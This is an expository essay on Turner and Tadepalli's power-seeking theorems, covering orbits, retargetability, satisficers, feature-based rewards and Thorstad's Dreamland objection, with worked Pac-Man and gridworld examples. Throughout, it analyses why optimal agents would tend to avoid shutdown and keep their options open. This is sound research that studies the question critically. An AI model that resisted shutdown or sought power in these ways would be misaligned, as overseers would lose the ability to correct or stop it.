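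The result about shutdown comes from this corollary. For most goals, a robot that maximises average reward will not settle in the exact centre of a room, but it may well pass through. It cannot pass through a terminal state, because once it enters, it stays there. If shutdown is a terminal state and the agent could stay in other states instead, then for most goals it does best to avoid being shut down. In Pac-Man, there are thousands of possible outcomes other than an immediate "game over", and the agent can reach none of them if it walks into the ghost.

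The corollary applies to agents with γ equal to 1 in this long-run sense. Power varies continuously with γ, so a strict advantage in power at γ = 1 persists for γ slightly below 1. Turner and colleagues do not prove a matching result for the probability that a move is optimal, and they leave the connection to future work. Their statement that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents, is a conjecture.

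### Shared destinations, loops and reversible moves

In online discussions of the paper, one critic argued that informal summaries made the theorems sound much more general than they are. Saying that most goals favour whichever action leaves "more options" omits conditions that rest on about twenty definitions. The critic gave examples of environments where the action that leaves more options is wrong for most goals.

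In one of them, five states form a one-way line. In each of the first four, the agent can stay or move on to the next, and the last state is shutdown. From the first state, a patient agent should move on unless that state has the highest reward of the five, so with five different rewards, moving on is optimal in 96 of the 120 members of the orbit. But moving on reduces the agent's power, because it can never return to the first state. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the first state has a power of 5/6 and the second 4/5.

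Turner replied that the two actions do not lead to separate sets of destinations. An agent that stayed could still reach every place where it could settle after moving on. Theorem 6.13 still applies to where the agent ends up, and only one goal in five makes shutdown the best place to stop, but the theorem doesn't determine the agent's next move.

According to the published paper, theorem 6.13 "dictates where average-optimal agents tend to end up", not how they get there. The paper extends the result to actions only at what it calls a fork in the road, where two actions lead to sets of long-run distributions that don't overlap. If one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends to be optimal and to gain power.

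A similar case is the environment where going north gives more power than going northeast but is optimal less often. The proof that north gains power uses the simplest permutation, which moves nothing, because the places where the agent can settle after going northeast are among those it can reach after going north. That overlap also rules out a fork. So the theorems do not make power-seeking optimal by definition, and showing that an action gains power does not show that it is optimal, which needs a separate argument.

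Loops cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent in state S can go to Z and back, or go to A and then B, with no way back from A or B. It can also stay in any state. After going to Z it can still reach all four states, but after going to A it can reach only A and B. Swapping A with Z and B with S seems to copy the smaller set of destinations into the larger one, which suggests that most goals favour Z over A.

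A is optimal twice as often as Z, even though Z has more power under the even draw (⅘, compared with ⅔ for A). With four different rewards, the orbit has 24 members. A patient agent goes to A if the highest reward is in A or B, which happens in 12 of them. It goes to Z in 6 and stays in S in the other 6.

Proposition 6.9 excludes this example because it compares complete options instead of reachable states. A policy in these theorems always picks the same action in the same state, so an agent that goes from S to Z will go to Z again whenever it returns to S. Its only options are to stay in Z or to alternate between Z and S. One of the options after A visits three states, passing through S and A and ending in B, and no permutation can turn it into an option that visits only two.

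The critic also objected that the theorems do not apply where the agent can take a reversible action. This is largely right for a comparison between two ordinary actions. If the agent can go right and come back, it can still reach everything on the left after going right, so the destinations overlap and there is no fork. But the objection does not affect shutdown, because corollary 6.14 compares one terminal state with everything else, whether or not the agent can undo its other moves.

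Proposition 6.6 can also compare the power of two states even when the agent can move freely between them, although the difference will be small. If the agent can move from either state to the other in one step with certainty, their power differs by at most (1−γ) times the range of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

The length of a cycle also matters, because a permutation can change which states an agent cycles through but not how many. If the smaller set of options includes a cycle through three states that is strictly best for some goal, the larger set must contain such a cycle too, however many other options it has.

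A longer dispute concerned a robot in a room with a vase. The paper says that proposition 6.9 "suggests" that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because breaking it would leave the robot fewer options. The critic answered that swapping "broken" and "intact" in every state turns each goal that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so most goals can't favour keeping it intact. Turner replied that this argument is about whether the vase eventually breaks, while the paper's claim is about breaking it now. A robot that leaves the vase intact can still break it later. The example therefore supports, at most, a tendency to delay an irreversible step. "Suggests" is appropriate because the exact conditions depend on how the room works.

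### Random dynamics

The objection about randomness is stronger. Turner and colleagues state their theorems for environments with random transitions, and the theorems hold there when their conditions are met. Suppose going left leads to a fair coin toss between two end states, and going right lets the agent choose between two other fair tosses, each over its own pair of end states. Swapping the left pair with one of the right pairs turns the left toss into one of the tosses available on the right. But the odds have to match exactly. If both tosses on the right were weighted 51 to 49, no permutation would work, because a permutation moves probabilities between states without changing their values.

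The critic applied this to a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random. Walking into a ghost is certain to lead to one particular "game over" state. After any safe move, the agent can't be certain of reaching any particular end state, because an end state includes the ghosts' positions. Permuting the states can't turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so neither theorem 6.13 nor its corollary shows that most goals favour survival. The critic says the paper's own Pac-Man example escapes the objection only because the ghosts in the original game move at random only when they can't kill.

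Turner answered that the theorems should almost hold in environments that almost have the right symmetry. If rewards are drawn uniformly, a small change in the odds should only slightly change the probability that an action is optimal.

We can test this on the original choice between the ghost and the two fruits. Suppose Pac-Man gets the fruit it aims for with probability 0.95 and the other fruit with probability 0.05. Under the even draw, this noise only slightly lowers the probability that a patient agent favours survival, from ⅔ with full control to 0.65.

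But the orbit claim is now false. With the utilities 10, 9.9 and 0, death is strictly better for four of the six orbit members, those in which the ghost gets the 10 or the 9.9. When the ghost gets the 9.9, the agent can expect at most 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from the fruits. However small the noise, some list of utilities has its top two values close enough together to produce this result.

The reply therefore gives up the claim about every orbit and keeps a claim about most reward functions by volume. That claim depends on the uniform distribution, which the orbit technique was meant to do without. The final paper's discussion acknowledges the underlying difficulty, which is that irregular randomness can make the condition of theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and leaves "almost similar" sets of long-run distributions to future work.

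## Getting a ratio and dropping the assumption of optimal choice

When Pac-Man chooses between a ghost and two fruits, a single swap guarantees only that at least as many permutations of a goal favor survival as favor death, although the actual count is 4 to 2. Turner gives the example of an environment with a million suitable swaps, which should produce stronger incentives than an environment with one. Turner and Tadepalli prove a theorem that derives a ratio from several permutations. The theorem also drops the assumption that the agent chooses optimally, requiring only that permuting the input to a decision rule can change what the rule picks.

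### From one permutation to several

Turner and Tadepalli call the input to a decision rule its parameter, written θ. In Pac-Man, θ could be the list of three utilities. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the rule picks an outcome in the set A when its parameter is θ, and define f(B | θ) likewise for the set B. Here A contains the ghost and B contains the two fruits. A parameter favours A if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), and favours B if f(B | θ) > f(A | θ).

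A rule is simply retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. Each orbit member that favours A then has its own partner that favours B, as before. The permutation doesn't have to be an involution. The earlier proof used one to show that the preference reverses, but this definition requires the reversal directly.

For a ratio of n to 1 we need n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ. A rule is n-fold retargetable if, for each orbit, we can choose n permutations that meet three conditions for every member θ that favours A:

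1. Each of φ₁θ, …, φₙθ favours B.
2. Each of them is an allowed parameter. This is automatic if the set of parameters is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains every permutation of each of its members.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points. If θ and θ′ both favour A and i ≠ j, then φᵢθ ≠ φⱼθ′.

By Theorem 3.6, if a rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then every orbit has at least n times as many members that favour B as favour A. Turner and Tadepalli write this as f(B | θ) ≥ⁿmost f(A | θ). When n = 1, this is the orbit claim of the earlier theorems.

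To prove this, suppose k members of an orbit favour A. Applying any one of the n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ to them gives k different parameters, because a permutation can always be undone. Conditions 1 and 2 ensure that all of these parameters are allowed and favour B. Condition 3 ensures that no two of the n groups share a member, so the orbit has at least n × k members that favour B.

With utilities listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, the two members of the orbit of (10, 5, 0) that favour death are (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5). Swapping it with the apple's gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). These are four different lists, so the ratio is at least 2 to 1. The same two swaps work in every orbit, because the first always gives the cherry strictly the highest utility and the second always does the same for the apple,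 so they never produce the same list.

The 2021 paper conjectured that the ratio would grow at least in proportion to the number of options, so that an action with 500 times as many options as another would be chosen under at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli prove this when the options on the right contain 500 copies of those on the left, and the swap that produces each copy leaves the other copies unchanged. Having more options is not enough, as the noisy Pac-Man choice shows. The agent there may get the fruit it did not aim for, so the right offers two lotteries, while the left offers one certain outcome. The right contains no copy of the left, and the orbit claim fails.

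### What happens without distinctness

Condition 3 is easy to overlook. An example in the appendix to Turner and Tadepalli's paper, adapted here to the utilities 10, 5 and 0, shows what it prevents. Imagine a peculiar rule that sends Pac-Man to the ghost for three of the six arrangements and to a fruit for the other three:

| Arrangement that leads to death | After swapping ghost and cherry | After swapping ghost and apple |
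|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 10, 0, 5 | 5, 10, 0 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0, 5, 10 | 10, 0, 5 |

Both swaps turn every arrangement that leads to death into one that leads to survival, so conditions 1 and 2 hold with n = 2. But of the six arrangements in the orbit, three lead to survival and three lead to death. Counting the entries in the last two columns would give a ratio of 6 to 3 because each arrangement that leads to survival appears there twice.

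Having many retargeting permutations therefore doesn't establish a large ratio. Each permutation alone shows that survival does at least as well as death, and a second one increases the ratio only if it leads to different members of the orbit.

### Four small decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the definition with four rules. The familiar one, picking the outcome with the highest utility, gives a ratio of 2 to 1.

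A rule that picks one of the three outcomes at random, regardless of the utilities, gives survival a probability of ⅔ under every parameter, so no member of any orbit favours death. The conditions for retargetability apply only to members that favour A, so the rule meets them trivially for every n. The word "retargetable" is therefore slightly misleading, since it also covers a rule that no parameter can influence, provided the rule already makes B more likely than A.

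The numerical rule uses no utilities. Its parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the rule picks the ghost if the number is 1 and a fruit otherwise. The permutations rearrange these six numbers and can send any number to any other, so all six are in one orbit. Swapping 1 with each of the numbers from 2 to 6 gives five permutations. They send the only parameter that favours death to five different parameters that favour survival, so the ratio is 5 to 1. It would still be 5 to 1 with one fruit or a hundred, because it reflects how somebody assigned the numbers to the outcomes.

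The stubborn rule picks the ghost, which means death, for every parameter. Permuting the parameter doesn't change this, so the rule is not retargetable from death to survival.

In his dissertation, Turner presents the stubborn rule as an objection in a dialogue about playing cards. One box contains a diamond, and another contains a heart and a spade. Alice argues that most parameters must lead an agent to draw from the box with two cards. Bob replies that the agent could ignore its parameter and always take the diamond. Alice concedes the point, but says that interesting agents are not like this, since the reward function used to train a Pac-Man player does affect what it learns. That may well be true, but it is a claim about training that one has to establish separately before applying the theorem.

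### Agents that settle for good enough

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. One might hope that such an agent would avoid the tendencies of a maximiser, since it doesn't push for the best possible outcome. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks at random, with equal probabilities, among all the options that reach the threshold. The table compares three thresholds with other rules, again for the utilities 10, 5 and 0:

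| Rule | Members favouring survival | Members favouring death | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Satisficer, threshold 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

With a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 is acceptable, so the satisficer behaves like a maximiser. With a threshold of 3, two outcomes are acceptable. If both are fruits, the agent always survives; otherwise it has an even chance of picking the ghost. With a threshold of 0, it accepts every outcome and chooses at random. Lowering the threshold changes how many orbit members tie, but the ratio never falls below 2 to 1.

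The result depends on the satisficer choosing randomly among acceptable options. A different satisficer might go through a fixed list, starting with the ghost, and take the first outcome worth at least 3. It would die in four of the six arrangements, those where the ghost's utility is 10 or 5, because the order of its list biases it toward the ghost.

A general result in the same paper covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, so it does not cover the fixed list. Suppose B contains n copies of A, and the swaps that produce the copies leave the full set of available options unchanged. If the options and the utilities are permuted together, each option keeps its expected utility. The rule therefore gives the copy of A under the new utilities the same probability that it gave A under the old ones. B contains the copy, so B is at least as probable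 as the copy. The rest of the argument is the same as for optimal choice, and the ratio follows from theorem 3.6.

Turner and Tadepalli list several designs that the result covers:

- agents that maximise or minimise expected utility;
- Boltzmann-rational agents, which pick an option with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected utility;
- agents that draw a few plans at random and take the best of them;
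- quantilizers, which choose at random from some top fraction of the options, provided that all options start out equally likely.

The minimiser chooses whatever its utility function ranks lowest, yet it survives in as many arrangements as the maximiser, because the lowest utility falls on a fruit as often as the highest does. The tendency to survive therefore comes from choosing among outcomes without regard to their names, when more of those outcomes involve staying alive, and not from competent pursuit of a goal.

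### What A, B and the parameter stand for

The proof of theorem 3.6 uses the facts that permutations can be undone and that separate groups add up. It does not involve power, survival or goals. Turner and Tadepalli note that they often treat A and B as events with probabilities, but that their results don't require this. The function f can return any real numbers. A lamp whose six-position dial turns it off at one setting and on at the other five satisfies the theorem in the same way as the numerical rule.

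The connection to power depends on the choice of A and B. Turner and Tadepalli argue that an agent can reach the larger set of outcomes only by staying alive or keeping its options open, so a rule that tends to pick from the larger set tends to seek power. The first part of this argument is a premise about the environment. If it is false, the theorem still holds but supports a different conclusion. If the numerical rule picked a fruit only at 1 and the ghost at the other five numbers, it would be retargetable from survival to death, also at 5 to 1.

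Their discussion of the video game Montezuma's Revenge includes a less artificial case, in which an agent has five possible first moves and four of them kill it. If the parameter assigns a reward to each move, a maximiser picks one of the four fatal moves in most of the orbit. If the parameter assigns rewards to the situations the agent could eventually reach, a maximiser picks the safe move in most of the orbit, because that move leads to many more of them. Both results are correct applications of the theorem. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over immediate actions less worrying, and less useful in practice, than retargetability over final outcomes.

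Thorstad makes a related objection to the 2021 theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. These states stand for internal processes such as counting sheep, and an agent can move freely between them but can never leave Dreamland. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and most reward functions favour entering it. Theorem 3.6 implies that if a patient agent could settle in any of 30 states in Dreamland or any of three in an ordinary room, the reward functions favouring Dreamland would outnumber those favouring the room by at least 10 to 1.

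Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers could remove the danger by telling them about it. If sophisticated agents would instead see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour, and we can infer little from shutdown being a single state.

The mathematics still holds despite the objection, but the objection shows how much the ratio depends on the parameter. If each of Dreamland's 30 states has its own reward, the ratio is 10 to 1 in Dreamland's favour. If one number covers all of them, Dreamland is a single outcome against three, and the ratio is 3 to 1 against it. The agent's surroundings are the same in both cases. Anyone who cites a ratio from the theorem needs to explain why the outcomes should be divided that way.

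### Questions on the Alignment Forum

The paper also drew technical questions on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. In the discussion of Turner and Tadepalli's paper, one commenter gave a small example of the cycles that pairwise majorities allow. It has three options and a parameter with three possible values, all in one orbit:

| Option | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
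| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 2 to 1, and the function is 2-fold retargetable in all three comparisons. The commenter therefore thought the symbol ≥ was a poor choice, since readers expect it to mark an ordering.

The commenter also suggested that considering only rules based on expected utility would not help, because the table stays the same when we permute the options and the parameter together. The table does stay the same if we rotate all three, but not if we swap two. For example, swapping X with Y and 1 with 2 would change the table by exchanging a 2 for a 3. Rules based on expected utility have to pass the test for swaps too, so the table does not show that they can produce this cycle.

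The proposed repair adds up amounts instead of counting orbit members. Over the members where the two options differ, the total for B must be at least n times the total for A. At n = 1 this gives a proper ordering, and at higher n it rules out cycles. In the table, every option has a total of 6, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie. The repair needs a stronger kind of retargetability, in which if A leads by some amount before the permutation, B must lead by at least that amount afterwards.

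Another participant welcomed the proposal, agreed with the parts they had been able to check in ten minutes, and encouraged a fuller write-up. The commenter later reported that the original relation is already transitive for functions that take only the values 0 and 1. This covers whether an option is optimal, the quantity used in many of the power-seeking results. With these values, the number of members favouring B minus the number favouring A equals B's total minus A's total, so the relation orders options by their totals and must be transitive. The problem therefore affects graded quantities, such as the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent picks an option.

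Another reader found the result impressive but was unsure how to think about power-seeking "at the level of orbits". This reader also asked how agents get around the theorems when they are trained with attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Part of the answer is that such an agent doesn't choose by the expected utility of outcomes alone, so the general result doesn't automatically apply to it. The same reader linked the result to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that resist shutdown, and suggested that an agent that accepts correction may have to care about means as well as ends.

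## Deciding what may be permuted

An orbit claim doesn't require a measure over goals, but it does require choosing what the permutations rearrange. A goal can assign its numbers to states, to everything an agent sees over its lifetime, or to a few features such as shape and position. In the same environment, one choice can produce an overwhelming majority of goals that favor staying alive, and another can produce an exact tie. Choosing what to permute therefore involves part of the same judgment as choosing a measure.

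### One environment, three kinds of goal

Turner's 2021 blog post *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* compares three kinds of goal. The agent in its example sees a small black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each step. In the smallest version, the image has four pixels and the agent acts for 50 steps. If the agent flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and its later actions don't affect what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control until the end.

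Suppose the goal is a reward function over states, and the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Only the final state matters, because the agent stays there for ever. Dying leads to one final state. Turner counts 16 final states for survival, one for each possible image, which gives a ratio of 16 to 1. The exact number is 8, because every flip switches the number of black pixels between odd and even, so a fixed number of flips can produce only half of the images.

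The goal could instead assign a utility to each complete sequence of images, which Turner calls an observation history. An agent that dies can get only one sequence. An agent that survives has four choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, and each series of choices produces a different sequence, so it can get 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹. Any of these can swap utilities with the single death sequence, so in every orbit, the members that favour pixel 2 outnumber those that favour pixel 1 by at least that factor. If a first move left the agent able to flip only two of the four pixels, the members that favour keeping all four would outnumber those that favour that move by at least 2⁴⁹ to 1, or about 560 trillion to 1.

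In the third case, the goal also depends on what the agent did. An action-observation history records each image and each attempted flip. A dead agent can still attempt flips, and every series of attempts is a different history even though nothing happens on the screen.

| What gets its own number | Available after pixel 1 (death) | Available after pixel 2 | Ratio for survival | Turner's verdict |
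|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 16 (8 by exact count) | 16 to 1 (8 to 1) | Moderate convergence |
| Observation histories | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ to 1 | Strong convergence |
| Action-observation histories | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1 to 1 | No convergence |

The tie in the last row comes from a symmetry. We can pair each history that starts with pixel 1 with the history that starts with pixel 2 and continues with the same attempts. Swapping the utilities within every pair turns a goal that favours death into one that favours survival, and vice versa. Each orbit therefore contains as many goals that favour death as goals that favour survival. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for such goals will tend to look like random twitching.

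Many goals of this kind still favour survival, including most of those that ignore the actions. But each has a counterpart in its orbit that favours death, such as a goal that gives a dead agent high utility for attempting flips in one particular order. Counting goals within an orbit gives that goal the same weight as any other, even though almost nobody would want to build an agent with it.

A chess experiment by Beal and Smith shows how much depends on what the random values are assigned to. They had a chess program assign a random value to each position at the end of its search, so the values carried no information about who was winning. Versions that searched deeper still consistently beat shallower ones. A move that leads to many later positions has more chances of reaching an extreme random value, so the deeper versions tended to keep their pieces mobile, which is good chess. A program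 that looks only one move ahead gives each available move a single random value, so it doesn't favor mobility.

### A log that nobody reads

In online discussions of the theorems, one critic objected to their dependence on labels. Suppose an agent writes about each of its actions on a blog that nobody reads, and the state description includes the blog. Different series of actions then never lead to the same state. If the agent has the same number of actions at every step, the states form a regular tree, and with independent and identically distributed rewards every state has the same power. The critic found it absurd that adding the blog, which changes nothing else in the world, could remove the tendency to avoid shutdown.

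Turner accepted the mathematics. There is no particular action that most goals over the enlarged states favour, since a goal can now reward any series of log entries. But reward functions from the original environment ignore the log, and among those functions the tendency to avoid shutdown is as strong as before.

He also denied that ordinary records have the same effect. A security camera's recording is part of the state, but a destroyed agent can no longer influence it, whereas the imagined log keeps recording what the agent attempts even after it has been blown up. The critic answered that an environment needs no explicit log if every past action can be worked out from its present state. Turner's post similarly concedes that if the agent can see the whole state of a world whose dynamics can be run backwards, each series of actions leads to a different state, which is essentially the case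 with no convergence.

The exchange ended without agreement, but to reach the usual conclusion about shutdown, both sides had to add the premise that realistic goals mostly ignore such traces. That premise is plausible, but it is a belief about which goals agents are likely to have, and orbit claims were supposed not to depend on such beliefs.

### Rewards that depend on features

Designers usually reward features, such as the number of dots Pac-Man has eaten, rather than choosing a separate reward for each state. Turner uses a small gridworld to show what happens when permutations rearrange features instead of states. From the starting square, an agent can go left to a plain square and on to a triangle, or right to a plain square and on to either a circle or a star. It can stay in any of these places, so it has two possible destinations on the left and three on the right.

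If each state has its own reward, swapping the two left-hand destinations with two on the right proves that at least half of each orbit favours going right. Turner conjectures that the share in such cases should be proportional to the number of destinations, which would make it 3/5 here. A direct count confirms this for a patient agent, since the highest of five different rewards is on the right in three fifths of the arrangements. If some rewards are tied, the arrangements favouring right still lead those favouring left by at least 3 to 2.

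Suppose that reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. The goal is then three numbers, one for each shape, and a plain square is worth 0. Going left is strictly better only if the triangle's number is positive and higher than the other two. Swapping that number with the circle's or the star's gives a different goal each time, and both of these goals favour going right. The guaranteed share rises to 2/3, although the grid is the same.

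Turner gives a condition under which a symmetry among states carries over to features. For example, one permutation swaps the triangle with the circle and the two plain squares with each other. If we move the agent from the triangle to the circle and then read off the shape, we get "circle". We get the same result if we first read off "triangle" and then swap the names of the two shapes. If both orders agree for every state, relabelling the features has the same effect as relabelling the states, and the usual proof applies.

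With other features, the proof may still work or may fail completely. Suppose that reward is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates, ax + by. In one of Turner's grids, going up leads to (0, 1), and going right makes (1, 0) available. Swapping a and b turns every goal that favours up into one that favours right. In another grid, the two sides look like mirror images, but no swap works:

| First move | Coordinates the agent can reach | Best value if a = b = −1 | Best value if a = b = 1 |
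|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| Right | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | −1 | 2 |

Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so each of these goals is the only member of its orbit. Left is better for the goal in one orbit and right is better for the goal in the other, so neither direction is better for most goals in the orbit sense.

The failure depends on allowing only permutations. If we also allowed sign changes, flipping the signs of both weights would turn every goal that favours left into one that favours right, and vice versa, so the two sides would tie in every enlarged orbit. The grid doesn't determine whether a weight of −1 counts as a relabelled weight of 1, so somebody has to decide that before counting.

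A coarse set of features can also remove almost all of the effect. Suppose one final state is death and 1,000 final states involve being alive. If each state has its own reward, the permuted goals that favor survival outnumber those that favor death by at least 1,000 to 1. If the goal depends only on whether the agent is dead or alive, it has just two rewards, and swapping them reverses the preference, so the ratio is 1 to 1. Turner calls this pair of features trivial, but an agent trained specifically to care about its own shutdown might have a goal that depends on little else.

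### When only some goals are plausible

One response is to keep the permutations of states but count only plausible goals, meaning those that somebody might specify. Turner and Tadepalli allow for this by defining a goal's orbit within a restricted set as only the permutations of the goal that belong to that set. The proof then needs a closure condition. Whenever a plausible goal favours the smaller set of outcomes, the permutations used in the proof must turn it into another plausible goal.

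Only the exceptions have to meet this condition. A plausible goal that already favours the larger set may have any number of implausible permutations. The Pac-Man utilities 10, 5 and 0, listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, show the possibilities:

| Plausible goals | Favour death | Favour survival | Closure condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six arrangements | 2 | 4 | Both swaps with the ghost meet it |
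| (0, 10, 5) and (0, 5, 10) | 0 | 2 | There are no exceptions to permute |
| (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0) | 1 | 1 | Only the swap with the cherry meets it |
| (10, 5, 0), (10, 0, 5) and (0, 10, 5) | 2 | 1 | No single swap meets it for both exceptions |

Adding plausible goals that favour survival can only help to meet the condition, but each added goal that favours death is a new exception that needs a partner. In the last row, where closure fails, goals that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by 2 to 1 in the full orbit, but the ratio is reversed among the plausible goals.

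Closure also explains why convergence returned when Turner's pixel-flipping goals stopped depending on actions. The symmetry that had cancelled the convergence swaps utilities between the living agent's histories and the dead agent's, so the dead agent's histories receive varied utilities. But those histories all contain the same images, so a goal that depends only on images must value them equally. The swapped goal is therefore outside the permitted set, and the argument for a tie fails. The closure requirement can thus block a proof of convergence in one setting and a proof of its absence in another.

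Most permutations of a realistic objective fail the condition. A football-playing program gets points for a touchdown, and a robot hand gets them for solving a Rubik's cube. Almost any shuffling of those rewards among all possible states would give some similar states very different rewards. Turner calls such objectives complex and implausible because they don't follow from a simple rule about observed features.

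Suppose ten on/off features describe each state, so there are 1,024 states, and the goal rewards the 512 in which the first feature is on. Permuting the states gives an orbit of more than 10³⁰⁶ goals, only 20 of which reward a single feature for being on or off. Even if all 20 favoured shutdown, the majority in the orbit would not noticeably change, so the orbit claim alone gives no information about the goals a designer would be most likely to write down.

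Permuting the features instead of the states keeps these simple goals together, but then the results depend on which weights are plausible. Turner's example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. The reward is a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end of a game against a fixed opponent. If any weight is positive, a capable agent gathers that resource, which it can't do if it loses early. This is true for every rearrangement of the weights. If every weight is negative, the agent gets rid of its resources and has no reason to avoid losing afterward, which is also true for every rearrangement.

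In a discussion of this example, one reader pointed out that an agent with a large initial stock might have to defeat its opponent first, so that nobody could interfere while it spent everything. Turner agreed that other games would create other incentives, but replied that in the standard game a player starts with few resources and can use them up quickly. Whether power is useful therefore depends on the details of the game as well as the weights.

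Turner thinks that designers can specify varied enough objectives for the closure condition to hold in the appropriate situations. He gives no general argument for this, and the gridworlds show that the condition can fail even with very simple features. In a note added in 2023 to *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, he calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His reason is that reward functions are not the goals of trained networks, which is a problem even if closure holds.

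Thorstad uses a human example to question whether permuted goals are plausible. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces someone who likes robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, one of the three crimes is the best choice in 18 of the 24 arrangements. Adding more crimes would increase that majority without making him any more likely to commit one.

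The set of values that Thorstad could easily have had includes his actual values but not most of their permutations, so it isn't closed under permutation. He argues that the same is true for a capable agent that learned its values from reasonably well-chosen training. Whether he is right is an empirical question about training. The robbery example doesn't answer that question, but it does show that the size of the orbit can't answer it either.

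### Counting preferences instead of utilities

The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 lead to the same decisions as 20, 10 and 0, or as 110, 105 and 100. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that if someone's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few consistency conditions, a utility function represents them, and that function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

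Turner therefore also defines orbits of preference orderings. To permute an ordering, we relabel the outcomes in every lottery it compares. He proves that permuting a consistent ordering has the same effect as permuting its utility function, so any majority among the utility functions in an orbit is also a majority among the preference orderings. Two different utility functions in an orbit never represent the same preferences, because they contain the same numbers in a different order, so neither can be a stretched or shifted copy of the other.

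This version removes the zero point and the unit, which eliminates a great deal of duplication. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 belong to a different orbit from 20, 10 and 0, but both correspond to the same orbit of preferences. This version still keeps the strength of preferences. Someone with the utilities 10, 5 and 0 is indifferent between the middle outcome and a fair coin toss between the other two, whereas someone with the utilities 10, 9 and 0 prefers the middle outcome. They order lotteries differently, even though they rank the three outcomes in the same way.

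The change also doesn't settle what counts as an outcome. Consistent preferences over action-observation histories still split evenly between pixel 1 and pixel 2. Turner infers that, in settings where the power-seeking theorems apply, consistency is some evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive, but that it is no evidence about the agent's behaviour when its preferences are over action-observation histories. The first claim also needs assumptions about how likely each member of an orbit is.

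### Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland is the strongest challenge to the choice of labels. It replaces shutdown with an inescapable network of harmless sheep-counting states, and the theorem that favoured avoiding shutdown then favours entering Dreamland. Three states are enough. An entry state and two others allow everything that the right room of the star-shaped environment allows: settling in either state, alternating between them, or visiting one before settling in the other. Swapping these three states with the three in the right room satisfies the conditions of proposition 6.9. So for most reward functions, at every discount rate, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going right. The same is true when Dreamland is compared with going left.

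In the theorems, an optimal agent already knows its whole environment. Telling it about Dreamland, which is how developers remove the danger on the first horn of Thorstad's dilemma, would therefore give it no new information. Most reward functions make entering Dreamland optimal because they give separate rewards to its states. An agent that only wants to fill a warehouse with boxes would give every sheep-counting state the same reward, so it could learn all about Dreamland and still have no reason to enter.

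The fix is incomplete even on its own terms. With a majority of 10 to 1 for Dreamland, a patient agent still prefers the ordinary room in one arrangement out of eleven. A capable agent might also be able to count sheep outside Dreamland. The outside would then contain a copy of Dreamland, and entering Dreamland would only give up options.

These replies preserve the idea that shutdown could be a lasting problem by denying that real agents resemble most members of an orbit. Someone who makes them can't infer that real agents will avoid shutdown merely because most members of an orbit do. To draw that conclusion, they need a reason to think that real goals distinguish between the states outside shutdown but not between the states inside Dreamland.

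On the second horn, sophisticated agents value Dreamland's similar states similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response but says that it abandons the counting argument. That is too strong, because we can still count if we assign a single value to all of Dreamland, which restores the majority for the ordinary room. But the response does abandon the idea that the environment alone determines what to count. If Dreamland's states may share a value because they are alike, so might many of the states in which the agent is alive. If all of those states shared one value, the count would be evenly split between dead and alive.

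The best reply comes from Turner's 2021 post *MDPs are not subjective*, written five years before Thorstad's paper. Turner was answering people who suspected that the theorems depend on how we choose to define the states of a Markov decision process (MDP). They might say, for example, that the "game over" state in Pac-Man is really a vast number of states that only look alike to us. Turner replies that an agent receives its observations in a definite encoding, such as game screens or camera images. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, that encoding and the rules of the game determine the model, so we don't choose its states.

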